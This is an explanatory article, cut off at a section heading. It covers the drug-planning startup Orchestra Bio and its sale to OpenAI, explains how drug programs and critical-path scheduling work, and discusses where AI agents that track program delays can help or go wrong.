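# Orchestra Bio's AI agents for managing drug development, 2022 to 2026

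## How a drug program is run

Orchestra Bio was a San Francisco startup whose software biotech and pharmaceutical companies used to plan drug-development programs and track progress and spending. Customers could have AI agents do some of this work, such as monitoring studies, tracking timelines and spotting likely delays (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*). OpenAI bought the company in October 2026.

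In the drug industry, a program is all the work needed to take one candidate drug from the laboratory to approval. Programs are unusual to manage because they can last longer than most staff stay, many of the people doing the work are employed by other companies, and the drug will most likely fail.

### From the laboratory to the first volunteer

A program starts with a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease. Biologists test whether blocking or boosting it helps in cells and animals. Chemists (or protein engineers, if the drug is to be an antibody) then make and test molecules against the target, sometimes thousands of them, until one looks good enough to carry forward as the candidate. The company's own scientists normally lead this stage, though they send much routine synthesis and testing to outside laboratories.

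Many programs also change owners during development. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) reports that large pharmaceutical companies got 65% of the new drugs they had approved between 2015 and 2021 from outside, mostly from biotech firms. So the team that runs the late trials has often inherited its early data from another organization.

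Before testing a drug candidate in people, the company has to learn from animal studies how much of it the body absorbs, how fast the body clears it, which organs it harms and at what dose. For most drugs this means toxicology studies in a rodent and a non-rodent species, under strict rules on record-keeping. Few small companies own an animal facility, so most hire a contract research organization (CRO), a company that runs laboratory studies or clinical trials for a fee. The drug company's toxicologist, or a consultant if it has none, decides the study design beforehand and reads the report afterward.

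Developing a drug also involves making it, which the industry calls chemistry, manufacturing and controls (CMC). A small company usually hires a contract manufacturer (CDMO) to develop the production process and run it. The CDMO first makes the drug substance, which is the active ingredient, and then turns it into drug product, the form a patient receives, such as a filled vial or a tablet. This work has to begin well before the animal studies end, because the animals need the drug too. A toxicology study that cannot start until the CDMO ships material has a dependency, meaning a link between two tasks where one cannot start or finish until the other has.

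Both lines of work contribute to the investigational new drug application (IND), which a company files with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug in people. It contains the animal results, a description of how the company makes the drug, and the plan for the first trial. Regulatory staff assemble it from what the toxicologists, manufacturing team, physicians and contractors send them. The trial can begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days of the filing. Clearing this review is a milestone, meaning a defined result or event that a program must reach before the next stage can begin.

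### The three phases and approval

Phase I tests safety and dose, typically in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase II gives the drug to perhaps a hundred or several hundred patients with the disease to see whether it seems to work and at what dose. Phase III compares it with a placebo or the existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and supplies most of the evidence for the FDA's decision.

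Patients enroll at sites, the hospitals and clinics that treat them during the trial. Inside the company, a chief medical officer or another physician is responsible for the trial's design, and a clinical operations team oversees the contractors. A CRO often does most of the rest, including recruiting patients, collecting their consent, monitoring, data management and statistics. According to Contrary Research's *Formation Bio*, TrialSpark, now called Formation Bio, started by selling software for these jobs and went on to run whole trials as a CRO. The CDMO keeps making the drug, in larger batches as the trials grow.

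If Phase III succeeds, the company applies for approval. The regulatory team compiles the results of every study and the full manufacturing record. FDA reviewers generally take eight months to a year to review a new drug, and they may also inspect the factory.

### How long it takes and how often it works

In its announcement of the purchase, OpenAI put the average time from target discovery to US approval at roughly 10 to 15 years. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite an average of 14 years from the first idea to launch, and 8 to 10 years from the first human study to approval. That leaves roughly four to six years for everything before the first human study.

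The clinical part has recently been at the long end, with a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). IQVIA is a very large CRO that also sells data about the industry. The median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an Applied Clinical Trials article by Brian O'Dwyer, IQVIA's head of global clinical development. Adding four to six years of earlier work to the 2025 median gives 14 to 16 years, so the lower half of OpenAI's range looks optimistic for a typical program. This sum is rough because it mixes averages and medians from different datasets.

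Part of the lengthening came from the gaps between trials, which grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). The trials themselves also got longer. O'Dwyer blames the gaps on late decisions about which drugs to pursue, misallocated staff and money, and teams that were not ready when their turn came. O'Dwyer's employer sells help with all of these problems, so there is reason for some caution about this diagnosis. If it is right, better tracking could recover only some of the lost time, since it can reveal that the next trial's drug supply is late but can't speed up a board's decisions.

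Approval rates depend heavily on what is counted. The usual method multiplies together the chances of passing each stage. The first two rows below come from earlier analyses that Schuhmacher and colleagues cite, and the third from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses data from Norstella's subsidiary Citeline.

| Years covered | Passed Phase I | Passed Phase II | Passed Phase III | Approved once filed | Phase I to approval |
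|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2011 | 64% | 32% | 60% | 83% | 10.4% |
| 2011–2020 | 52% | 28.9% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 7.9% |
| 2014–2023 | 47% | 28% | 55% | 92% | 6.7% |

Phase II has the lowest success rate in every row. The overall success rate falls from row to row, but the last two periods overlap by seven years, so they are hardly independent.

Schuhmacher and colleagues used a different method and got about twice the latest figure. They compared the 2,092 active ingredients that 18 large companies had in trials between 2006 and 2022 with the 274 new drugs the FDA approved for those companies. The companies' approval rates averaged 14.3%, ranging from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. Pooling all the drugs gives 13.1%. The method is imprecise because some of the drugs were still in trials when the count stopped.

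Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* explains that the Citeline dataset contains 10,954 pairings of a drug with a disease. Schuhmacher and colleagues instead count each drug once and stop at its first approval. Suppose a company tests a drug in four diseases and gets it approved for one. That is one success in four attempts by the first method, but one in one by the second. The samples differ too, since the 14.3% comes entirely from big, experienced companies. A small biotech with a single drug should probably expect something between the two figures. By either method, most programs that reach human trials end without a medicine, so a manager helps the company by finding out early that a drug is failing.

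### The program manager's week

In *Get with the Program!* (2026), Arthur Tzianabos, a biotech chief executive who once ran program management at the drug company Shire, describes two jobs at the center of a drug program. The program lead is something like the program's chief executive and owns the strategy. The program manager is its chief operating officer, who builds the operating plan with the team, maintains the timelines, flags risks, and runs the meetings and the flow of information. They work with a program team that has members from research, animal studies, manufacturing, clinical, regulatory and commercial.

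Small companies make do with less than this ideal. Tzianabos's firm, Lifordi Immunotherapeutics, has fewer than 15 people. Its chief medical officer doubles as program lead, an outside consultant helps with program management, and the management team reviews the program every week. By September 2026, the company had finished a study of healthy volunteers in Australia and was enrolling arthritis patients in Eastern Europe.

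In a hypothetical week, the CDMO emails on Monday to say that a batch of vials will ship three weeks late. The program manager checks the schedule, a spreadsheet, and sees that the first trial site expects those vials in June. The clinical lead has to say whether the site could open later or start with a smaller shipment. On Tuesday a CRO sends a draft toxicology report of some 300 pages. The manager only needs to know whether the top dose has changed, because the dose determines how much drug the CDMO must make. On Wednesday the finance department asks how much work the CRO has done but not yet billed. On Thursday the program team meets and argues about the June delivery. By Friday the manager has put the new date on a slide for the chief executive.

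The delivery date now exists in an email, a spreadsheet, a slide and probably a budget forecast, and when it changes again someone will have to correct each of them by hand. The duplication arises because each group uses the format that suits its own work. Contractors write reports to document their studies, accountants keep ledgers by supplier and month, and executives want slides. The CRO and the CDMO also have their own systems, which the company often cannot see into. When OpenAI bought Orchestra, it similarly described teams working across departments and outside partners with disconnected systems. Orchestra claimed the problem takes "weeks of manual effort" in *Orchestra Bio*, its b2match entry for an October 2025 industry meeting in Boston, but did not specify whose weeks or how often.

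Unlike both companies, Tzianabos had no product to promote. The essay draws on experience, offers no data, and attributes the trouble mostly to people. Clinical staff may not know how long it takes to turn drug substance into filled vials, and manufacturing staff may be told that a dosing schedule has changed but not why. Tzianabos says this leads to missed milestones, wasted batches and blame. A shared, current plan would help with the lead time for vials, but it would do much less for the other problems Tzianabos lists, such as decisions that nobody is responsible for and executives who don't trust their team.

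### Software for plans, and agents

Companies have long used portfolio-management software to record the plans, staff and budgets of many projects in one place, so that an executive can see that two programs need the same toxicologist in March. The software can store milestones and dependencies and shift later dates when an earlier one slips. Many such tools also work out the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the earliest finish. But people have to keep the software up to date, and if nobody enters a changed date that the CDMO sent by email, the plan still shows the old one.

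In its Boston entry, Orchestra wrote that older tools "only organize work". It said its own software would read scientific reports to judge progress toward milestones, connect to accounting systems to compare spending with the budget, and answer questions from a store of company knowledge. In a job advertisement, *Senior Backend Engineer*, it wrote that scientists, program managers and executives had to see how their work fitted together.

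The AI agents were supposed to do the reading and the updating. An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to carry out a task in several steps with tools and data. A plain chatbot can summarize the toxicology report if someone pastes it in. In the invented week, an agent might detect that the report has arrived, find the top dose, compare it with the dose assumed in the plan, and draft a note about the difference to the program manager and the manufacturing lead. It can also get any of those steps wrong. If it misreads the dose, it may write a clear note about a problem that doesn't exist, or miss a real one.

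Most AI in the drug industry is used to find targets and design molecules, whereas Orchestra sold help with running the drug program afterward. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reported that 75% of AI-enabled programs at "emerging biopharma" companies, IQVIA's term for the industry's smaller firms, got through Phase I in the latest three-year window, well ahead of comparable programs without AI. The group of AI-enabled programs was small, it did no better than its peers in Phase II, and success rates for the industry as a whole did not change. Those companies had also mostly used AI to choose what to make, so their results are not evidence about whether AI helps run a program.

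## Orchestra Bio from its founding to its sale

Ashoka Rajendra and Andy Xu founded Orchestra Bio in San Francisco in autumn 2022. Rajendra became chief executive and Xu ran the technology. On October 20, 2026, when the sale became public, Rajendra wrote that the company had started exactly four years earlier. *Senior Software Engineer*, an early Orchestra job advertisement, also puts the founding in autumn. Built In's directory entry, *Orchestra*, gives 2021, but Rajendra is more likely to be right.

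AiSeek's *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio, a Software Startup Backed by Roughly $20 Million* (2026) points out that Orchestra Bio is separate from Orchestra BioMed, a Nasdaq-listed maker of medical devices. The company is also separate from Planisware Orchestra, a rival planning product that Planisware sells to project-management offices.

### The founders and their investors

Rajendra came from Benchling, which makes software that laboratories use to record experiments and track samples. Rajendra worked there in product management, on the research and manufacturing side, according to *OpenAI抢滩AI制药* (衡宇, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Orchestra described its founders as "early Benchling leaders" in a later job advertisement, *Senior Fullstack Engineer* (2025), and said in the earlier one that the founding team had also built products at Apple and Salesforce.

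This is a good background for building software that scientists will accept. It is less obviously preparation for running drug programs, and neither advertisement mentions a founder who had run one. Benchling's users mostly work in laboratories, whereas many of a program manager's problems start at a contractor or in a budget meeting. Orchestra may have hired or consulted people with experience running drug programs.

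Xu's earlier career is uncertain. 衡宇 reports that Xu studied computer science at Peking University and then Johns Hopkins, took an MBA at Berkeley and spent nearly 19 years at Microsoft. That may be the history of a different Andy Xu. Orchestra did not list Microsoft among the founding team's former employers, an unlikely omission if Xu had worked there that long.

Orchestra first raised money in a seed round, the funding a startup uses to build its first product. The investors were four firms, Andreessen Horowitz, 8VC, Insight Partners and Definition Capital. Orchestra named them in its early, undated advertisement but did not say how much they had invested. Jay Rughani, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, lists Orchestra in his profile on the firm's website among the investments he helped lead.

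The company worked in stealth, avoiding publicity, for almost three years. 衡宇 dates its public debut to August 2025, when it had between 10 and 20 employees. That October, Orchestra told job applicants that it had "just emerged from stealth with $20M in funding" and named the original four investors and a fifth, Haystack. The $20 million seems to be the total raised by then. It is unclear how much of it came from the seed round, and whether Haystack joined that round late or invested in a later one.

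The company stayed small. Built In lists 17 employees but gives no date. The job site Simplify puts the number at 20 by July 2026, up 18% in a quarter, which implies about 17 in the spring.

Simplify also gives job seekers a short case against the company, arguing that $20 million doesn't last long against established competitors, that drug companies and CROs are slow to buy software, and that Microsoft, Benchling or Smartsheet could add similar features to products their customers already have. These are generic worries about a startup selling to large companies, but the one about Benchling is somewhat convincing, because a biotech that already keeps its experiments in Benchling might prefer to get its planning software from the same supplier. Belonging to OpenAI would help with money and access to large customers. Neither founder is known to have given these as reasons for selling.

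### From shared projects to AI agents

Orchestra began with software for collaboration between companies. In the early advertisement, which probably dates from 2023 or 2024, it promised "to make biotech collaboration a click away". It argued that single institutions were giving way to networks of small biotechs, contract researchers and manufacturers, and large drug companies, and gave the joint work on tests, treatments and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. It said that working with another organization remained slow and risky because software had not caught up with this change.

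The company also had ambitions beyond medicine, mentioning engineered crops and sustainable consumer and industrial goods in the same advertisement. It said it already had customers with a range of scientific uses and wanted to find common solutions for them.

According to a description from this period that is still on Simplify, the software was supposed to help biotech companies, CROs, CDMOs and large drug companies find partners, share data, manage joint projects and agree on who decides what. It focused on the network around a project rather than on any one company.

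In the hypothetical week described earlier, the CDMO might have changed its shipping date on a page it shared with the drug company. That would have saved the program manager some copying, but sharing a page works only if the CDMO takes part, and a CDMO with 50 clients has little reason to learn a different system for each of them. A drug company can buy and use planning software without asking anyone else, which makes it easier to sell. That may be why Orchestra changed direction, though it gave no reason in its advertisements.

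By October 2025, Orchestra Bio was selling a system for managing research and development inside one company. In its b2match entry for the Boston meeting of October 14–17, it offered to help a biotech make a plan across science, finance and operations, and said its software then "autonomously tracks progress against that plan". On October 24, it advertised for an engineer and described its mission as making "every R&D dollar count". In the earlier advertisement, it had started from the belief that science goes faster when organizations work together. The company no longer mentioned crops in its pitch, which was now about turning discoveries into medicines, but it still counted biomanufacturing among its customers' fields.

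The engineer would work on tools for comparing routes to market by time, cost and technical risk. The job also included building displays of how tasks depended on one another and screens where scientists would manage their studies every day. The company also wanted to use large language models (LLMs) to propose and evaluate scenarios, and to infer progress and risks from unstructured data such as study reports. All of this appears under the heading of challenges for the new employee to tackle, so it is better evidence of what Orchestra wanted to build than of what already worked.

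Orchestra compared its aim to what modern tools had done for software development, but conceded that a software team can release updates daily while a drug program takes years. Software teams can also fix a failed attempt the same afternoon, whereas a drug company that picks the wrong dose for a six-month toxicology study has to repeat the study.

Neither the Boston entry nor the October 2025 advertisement uses the word "agent" for the software. By July 27, 2026, API Evangelist's *Orchestra*, an entry in a catalog of software companies, described the product as "an agentic operations platform for drug development". The entry lists shared roadmaps for executives and scientific teams, AI agents that automate operations, and support for decisions about scenarios, planning and managing CROs. The original idea had been to give drug companies and their contractors a place to work together, but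 the product now helped drug companies oversee those contractors.

The move to agents was probably in part a change of label. In the Boston entry, Orchestra had already claimed that its software could read reports and compare spending with the budget without much human help, which many software companies would have called an agent by 2026. But the technology changed too. ChatGPT appeared about six weeks after the founding date that Rajendra gave, so the company can hardly have planned its first product around language models that could read a toxicology report.

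API Evangelist also found that Orchestra published no API, an interface that lets other companies' software connect to a product. It scored the company 0 out of 100 for how easily outside AI agents could use the product. The score covers only what a company publishes, so it does not rule out private connections, and Orchestra had said that its software connected to accounting systems. But without a published API, a customer's engineers would have had to ask Orchestra how to connect another system. This was a limitation for a product sold on bringing scattered information together, though a common one in a company of 20 people.

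### The sale to OpenAI

OpenAI announced the purchase on Tuesday, October 20, 2026. It did not disclose the price or say when it would release the tools it planned to build, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio to Develop AI Tools for Drug Programs* (2026). Mills mentions that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, reportedly paid about $400 million for another startup, Coefficient Bio, in April. That figure is a poor guide to Orchestra's price, since Coefficient's founding team had worked on computational drug discovery, a different business. Without a price, it is impossible to tell whether Orchestra's investors made a large profit or only recovered their money.

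Orchestra's team and technology are joining Rosalind, OpenAI's collection of models and tools for life-sciences research. OpenAI introduced the specialized model GPT-Rosalind in April 2026. According to 衡宇, scientists can use it to review literature, study drug targets, reason about proteins and chemistry, and design experiments. They can combine the model with scientific data and software in the Rosalind Workbench. OpenAI had earlier built GPT-4b micro, a protein-engineering model, for the longevity company Retro Biosciences. Most of these tools are for finding drugs, so Orchestra adds software for managing their development.

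OpenAI said it wanted to help scientists make discoveries and also "manage the work needed to turn them into treatments that reach patients sooner". Rughani, quoted on the a16z page, emphasized cost more, writing that OpenAI wants scientists to develop more medicines "with smaller teams and less capital". Lower costs don't necessarily get treatments to patients sooner. An agent that prepares the weekly status report might let a company employ fewer program managers without shortening the trial. Rughani's firm was also one of the sellers, so Rughani had a reason to be enthusiastic.

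Anthropic has set up its own laboratory to test molecules that its models design, while OpenAI has gone after project management. 衡宇 sees this as a split between the two companies, but the split is only partial, because OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a tool for discovery. OpenAI already works with Moderna, Novo Nordisk and Amgen. Companies of that size run many programs and have departments for planning them, so they would be obvious customers for Orchestra's agents. They would also be a harder test than a biotech with one or two drugs, because they have more old systems to connect and more people whose work would have to change.

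### What is on the public record

Most public information about Orchestra comes from the company, its investors and its buyer, all of which have a stake in it. This information is largely job advertisements, short promotional entries and OpenAI's announcement. Reporters such as Mills and 衡宇 covered the sale, but they describe the product briefly and do not report trying it. The directories are independent in principle, but they often seem to reuse the company's wording, sometimes long after it is out of date.

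The available descriptions do not identify the language models that the agents ran on. Orchestra mentioned only "LLMs" in its October 2025 advertisement, and neither Mills nor 衡宇 names a model. The job directory Hotfix lists Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services among the company's technologies, but each offers models from several developers, so the listing hardly narrows the possibilities. This makes the agents harder to judge, because how often they misread a report would depend heavily on the model. Language models also improved a great deal between the company's debut and its sale, and Orchestra could have switched models more than once. An error that was common in the product in August 2025 may therefore have been rare by October 2026.

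## Planning a program and tracing a delay

Orchestra's main offer was a single plan for a whole drug program, with software to show how a change in one part affected the rest. The company's b2match entry promoted it as a plan across science, finance and operations, and API Evangelist described it as a shared roadmap. Simplify says the software also covered hiring and experiment tracking.

Departments need a common plan because they use the same dates for different purposes. The regulatory team can't complete the IND until the CDMO finishes testing a batch, so it needs to know when that will happen. The clinical team uses the same date to tell sites when to expect the drug, and the finance team uses it to predict when the invoice will arrive.

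EconoTimes reports that when a date changed, Orchestra's software showed how the change might affect other work, and its agents compiled information and possible responses for scientists and program leaders, who remained responsible for the decisions. The tasks Mills lists, such as tracking timelines and spotting likely delays, fit this account.

Neither article explains how the software worked out the effects of a delay. Planners have had a standard way to do this since the late 1950s, when DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed the critical-path method for building and maintaining chemical plants. Any software that traces delays through a plan has to do something similar.

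### The critical-path method

The planner first lists the tasks, estimates how long each will take, and records the dependencies between them. The software then goes through the plan from the beginning to find the earliest dates. A task that depends on nothing can start at once. Any other task can start when the last of the tasks it depends on has finished:

- earliest start = the latest of the earliest finishes of the tasks it depends on
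- earliest finish = earliest start + duration

Next the software goes backward from the end date to find how late each task could run without moving that date:

- latest finish = the earliest of the latest starts of the tasks that depend on it
- latest start = latest finish − duration

A task's float is its latest start minus its earliest start, which is how long it can slip without delaying the program's finish. Tasks with no float are on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks.

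Suppose a small biotech wants to give its drug to the first patient in a Phase I trial. It has enough drug from an earlier batch for a 7-month animal safety study. Meanwhile, its CDMO takes 4 months to make a new batch for the trial and 2 more to test it. The IND needs the results of both the animal study and the batch test. Preparing it takes 1 month, and the FDA's review takes another. The clinical team needs 3 months to prepare the sites and cannot begin until the trial's design is final at month 6, meaning six months after the plan starts.

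| Task | Depends on | Duration | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest finish | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal safety study | Nothing | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Make the batch | Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Test the batch | Making the batch | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Prepare the IND | Animal study, batch test | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| FDA review | IND | 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Prepare the sites | Final trial design (month 6) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

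The CDMO finishes testing at month 6, but the regulatory team has to wait until month 7 for the animal results. The team finishes the IND at month 8, the FDA's review ends at month 9, and the first patient can then get a dose. The critical path runs through the animal study, the IND and the review.

The batch has 1 month of float, because the IND would still start at month 7 if the CDMO finished a month late. Making and testing the batch share this month, so if the CDMO takes 5 months to make it, testing can't take longer than planned.

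Site preparation has no float either, so the dosing date depends on two separate lines of work both finishing on time. If each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that both do is 64%, before counting the risk to the batch. The basic method doesn't account for this because it uses a single number for each duration. A plan with several chains of nearly equal length will usually finish later than the date calculated from its critical path.

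### What a failed batch does to the plan

Now suppose the batch fails its test at month 6. The CDMO starts again at once and needs another 6 months to make and test a replacement, so it finishes at month 12. The regulatory team prepares the IND by month 13. The FDA finishes its review at month 14, and the first patient gets a dose that month.

The batch is 6 months late, but this delays dosing by only 5 months because the schedule had one month of float. A manager who added 6 months to the old dosing date would get month 15, which is one month too late.

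The critical path has also moved and now runs through the new batch, the IND and the review, so any further delay at the CDMO delays the first dose by the same amount. If the CDMO has no free production slot for two months, dosing moves to month 16. The animal study, which had no float before, now has 5 months. This is of little use, since the study has already been running for six months and can't be paused.

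The sites have also gained 5 months of float, which is more useful. The clinical team was about to start preparing them at month 6, when the batch failed. If the team goes ahead as planned, the sites will be ready at month 9 and wait 5 months for the drug, by which time some of the nurses trained for the trial may have left. The team could start as late as month 11, and starting at month 9 would keep 2 months in reserve.

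A company can easily miss this kind of effect when each department keeps its own schedule. The manufacturing lead knows about the failed batch on the first day and reasonably spends the week on the phone with the CDMO. Nobody on those calls is thinking about the trial sites. If the clinical team hears about the failure at a meeting three weeks later, it may already have signed contracts with hospitals.

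### Comparing possible responses

A scenario is a copy of the plan with one or more changes, so that a manager can see the consequences without altering the real plan. Orchestra's October 2025 advertisement showed that the company wanted language models to propose scenarios as well as evaluate them.

There seems to be no published example of the options Orchestra's agents produced. In the invented case, an agent could offer the program manager the following options, with the dosing date calculated for each.

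| Response | First dose | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Remake the batch and change nothing else | Month 14 | Whether the CDMO can start at once |
| Write most of the IND in advance, leaving half a month of work after the test | Month 13.5 | Whether the regulatory staff have time |
| Make a smaller batch in 3 months instead of 4 | Month 13 | Whether it is enough for the first patients |
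| File the IND with data from the earlier batch, so only dosing has to wait for the new one | Month 12 | Whether the two batches are similar enough for the FDA |
| Investigate the test and show by month 7 that the laboratory made an error | Month 9 | Whether the evidence supports that |

The savings don't always add together. A smaller batch saves 1 month by itself, and filing with the earlier data saves 2. Doing both saves 3 months and moves the first dose to month 11, because the new batch is still the last thing to arrive. But writing the IND in advance saves no more time once the company has filed with the earlier data, because the IND is no longer delaying anything. Software can check every combination in a moment, which people rarely do in a meeting.

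The choice depends on more than dates. If the company files with the earlier data, the FDA could refuse to let the trial start, but the company could then submit the new batch's results at month 12 and would probably end up at about month 14, where it would have been anyway. It would have wasted some work and perhaps tried the FDA's patience. The last response has the best date but deserves the most suspicion. A manufacturer isn't allowed to keep retesting a batch until it passes, and a quality department under pressure to find a laboratory error might report one that didn't happen. The sensible course would be to investigate the test while the CDMO prepares to make another batch.

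Each of these judgments needs someone with the right expertise, so it is reasonable for agents to prepare options and people to decide, as EconoTimes describes. But the agent still has a lot of influence over the outcome. If it leaves out the option of filing with earlier data, a tired manager may not think of it, and the company loses two months without anyone having chosen the delay. If it sorts the options by date, the most tempting one comes first. An experienced manager would probably notice such problems, but the list is more useful to companies that lack experienced managers.

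It is less clear whether the software or a person makes smaller decisions. Orchestra said that its software "autonomously tracks progress", which could mean that an agent changed dates in the shared plan by itself or suggested changes for someone to approve. The difference matters because the clinical team may postpone the sites once a new date is in the plan. A company could reasonably let an agent enter a routine shipping date but require a person to confirm a failed batch.

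### What a language model adds to scheduling software

Everything in the two tables except the list of responses and the judgments is arithmetic. Ordinary scheduling software does this arithmetic exactly every time, without a language model. It also recalculates the sites' float as soon as someone enters the new date for the batch.

Someone does have to enter it, though. In the example, the failure first reaches the company in an email from the CDMO. The email might not contain the word "failed". It might mention, in the fourth paragraph, that one lot was out of specification for purity and that an investigation was open. An agent that reads the mail could then go through these steps:

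1. Recognize that the message may mean a failed batch.
2. Match the CDMO's lot number to "Test the batch" in the plan, and not to some other lot.
3. Look in the contract and earlier messages for how long a replacement would take, or draft a question to the CDMO if they don't give an answer.
4. Put the new duration into a scenario and have the scheduling software recalculate the dates.
5. Write to the manufacturing, regulatory and clinical leads about what has changed for each of them, with some possible responses.

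Only the fourth step, calculating the dates, belongs to traditional software. A language model that calculates dates in its own prose can make mistakes that a scheduling program would not, so a sensible design would have the model supply the inputs to a scheduling tool. It is unknown whether Orchestra built its product this way.

The first step is harder than it looks because real failures are rare. Suppose a company's contractors send it 200 emails a week, and an agent wrongly treats 2% of them as signs of a delay. The program manager gets four false alarms a week, or about 200 a year, and perhaps a handful of real ones. After a month or two, the manager will stop reading the alarms carefully. If the agent is set to raise fewer alarms, it will miss more of the vague messages, which are the ones a manager most needs help with.

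CDMOs sometimes give bad news by phone first, and an agent that reads only email and documents would miss it until someone wrote it down. Working out progress from long scientific reports is a similar but harder problem.

### Orchestra and portfolio-management software

Orchestra said in its entry for the Pharma Partnering, Drug Safety & PPM Summit that older tools "only organize work" and that its own product "moves beyond" them. PPM stands for project portfolio management, so some attendees presumably used those older tools.

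This was unfair to the older tools when it came to scheduling. Microsoft Project and Oracle's Primavera have calculated critical paths for decades, and either could work out that the failed batch delays dosing by 5 months. Established products also handled much more than single projects. Planisware advertises its unrelated product, also called Orchestra, as covering everything from managing a portfolio to carrying out projects. It promotes another product, Horizon, as an "AI-powered" platform that helps companies move resources quickly when priorities change. Horizon is for IT departments, so it is weak evidence of what Planisware offered drug companies, but it shows that vendors of portfolio software were marketing AI as well as startups.

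Condor (2026), which sells software for managing clinical trial finances, also advertised scenario tools for modeling late enrollment or changes in when sites open. Users could run scenarios without changing the record of what had happened, and could compare versions of a forecast side by side. Condor promised R&D teams "one source of truth", much like Orchestra's single plan, and said it wanted to bring clinical operations and finance teams together. Because it focused on finance, it competed with only part of what Orchestra offered. In the example, a forecast like Condor's would be useful for showing how much five months of waiting sites would cost.

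Orchestra's claim is more convincing for keeping the plan up to date, which older software leaves to people. If its agents could reliably find the news in emails and reports and connect it to the right task, they would remove the main reason that plans go stale. That would set Orchestra apart from the traditional tools, though probably not for long. By 2026 a company could have kept Microsoft Project and had a general-purpose AI agent read the mail and enter the dates. The company would have had to set up the connections and permissions itself, and Orchestra was in effect selling a way to avoid that tedious work. The established vendors also had an advantage because they already held their customers' plans.

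### When the plan itself is wrong

Tracing a delay only works if the plan describes the program correctly. Suppose that in the example nobody had recorded that the IND depends on the batch test. When the batch fails, the software moves the batch to month 12 but leaves the first dose at month 9, three months before the drug exists, because the plan doesn't link the two. Someone would notice this in a plan with six tasks, but in one with 600 tasks spread over several departments, they might not notice until the regulatory team asked for the test results.

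An unnecessary dependency causes the opposite problem, a needless delay. If the FDA would accept data from the earlier batch, the IND is waiting for the new batch only out of habit, and the company loses two months. The software can't detect this from the plan, because habits and legal requirements look identical there. A language model might, if it has enough information about how other companies file. Finding such dependencies could be one of the more valuable things an agent does, but the regulatory lead would still have to check them.

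Wrong durations are more common and harder to see. Suppose the planner enters 1 month for testing the batch when it really takes 2. The software then gives the batch 2 months of float instead of 1. When the CDMO asks to start 2 months late to fit in another client, the program manager agrees because the plan shows no delay to the first dose. The CDMO makes the batch by month 6 and tests it by month 8, and the first dose slips to month 10. The error was in the plan from the start, but it caused no delay until the manager relied on it.

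Estimated durations also tend to be too short. A contractor that wants the work has a reason to quote a short time, and a program lead who wants the board's approval has a reason to believe it. An agent could help by comparing each estimate with how long similar tasks took. But a biotech with one drug has almost no such history, so the agent would have to rely on published averages or on data from other companies, which may not want to share it.

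Planisware's drug-industry material says the main challenge pharmaceutical and medical-device executives mention is good data. Planisware sells software for organizing such data, but the point is hard to dispute. An agent lets a company correct its plan more often, but it is also a new source of errors. If the agent matches the CDMO's message to the wrong lot, the software will recalculate every later date based on a failure that didn't happen to that lot.

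*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes this danger in a chemistry agent. The agent was checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver and bile ducts when it made a small error and carried on. Mukherjee is concerned that a wrong answer can become the basis for the next decision by affecting which tools the agent uses and what evidence it considers. Schedules are unusually exposed to this problem because scheduling software is designed to pass a change on to everything that depends on it. The usual remedy is to link each date to the message or document it came from, so that a manager who doubts month 14 can go straight to the CDMO's email. Condor advertises something similar for its forecasts, which users can trace back to data from individual trials.

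### How to test an agent on scheduling

There seem to be no public figures for how often Orchestra's agents noticed a delay or traced one correctly. General tests of language models on scheduling puzzles would be of limited help, because the puzzles normally supply the tasks, durations and dependencies, and the model has to calculate the dates. An agent with a scheduling tool doesn't need to do that calculation itself, and in a drug program most of the difficulty is in getting those inputs right.

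A drug company could run a more useful test on a program it has already finished. It would give the agent the plan as it stood on some date, then feed it the later emails and reports one at a time, in the order they arrived. For each real delay, the company would record whether the agent flagged it, how many days before or after the program manager noticed it, whether the agent changed the right task, and how close its new date was to the actual one. The company would also count false alarms, because an agent that found 9 delays out of 10 would still be nearly useless if it raised 500 false alarms a year.

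The test should compare the agents' work with what the team managed at the time, since program managers also miss things. Giving the same messages to a junior planner with ordinary scheduling software would also be useful. If the planner did nearly as well in two hours a week, the company would have a cheap alternative, at least until it had more programs than one planner could follow. The test would not show whether drugs reached patients sooner. In the example, an agent that reads the CDMO's email within a minute can keep the clinical team from opening its sites too early, but the new batch still takes six months.

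## Planning a clinical trial and its logistics

Published accounts of what Orchestra's agents did for clinical trials are short and general. Mills lists study monitoring among the jobs customers could delegate, and API Evangelist mentions support for decisions about managing CROs. On a page for an event about AI in biotech, Orchestra Bio wrote that it "builds and deploys agents to help manage R&D programs and operations". None of these descriptions mentions hospitals, ethics approval, enrollment or drug supply, so it is unclear how much trial planning the agents did.

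Even "monitoring studies" is ambiguous. In a clinical trial, monitoring usually means checking that sites protect patients, record data accurately and follow the protocol, the trial's written plan. CROs employ people who visit hospitals to do this. But Mills lists the task next to tracking timelines and spotting delays, so it more likely means following a study's progress, which is much easier for an agent and where a mistake is less likely to hurt a patient. The studies could also have been in animals.

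"Managing CROs" could cover anything from chasing an overdue report to deciding whether to replace the contractor. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI wants future agents to help teams follow studies and coordinate the work.

### Opening the sites

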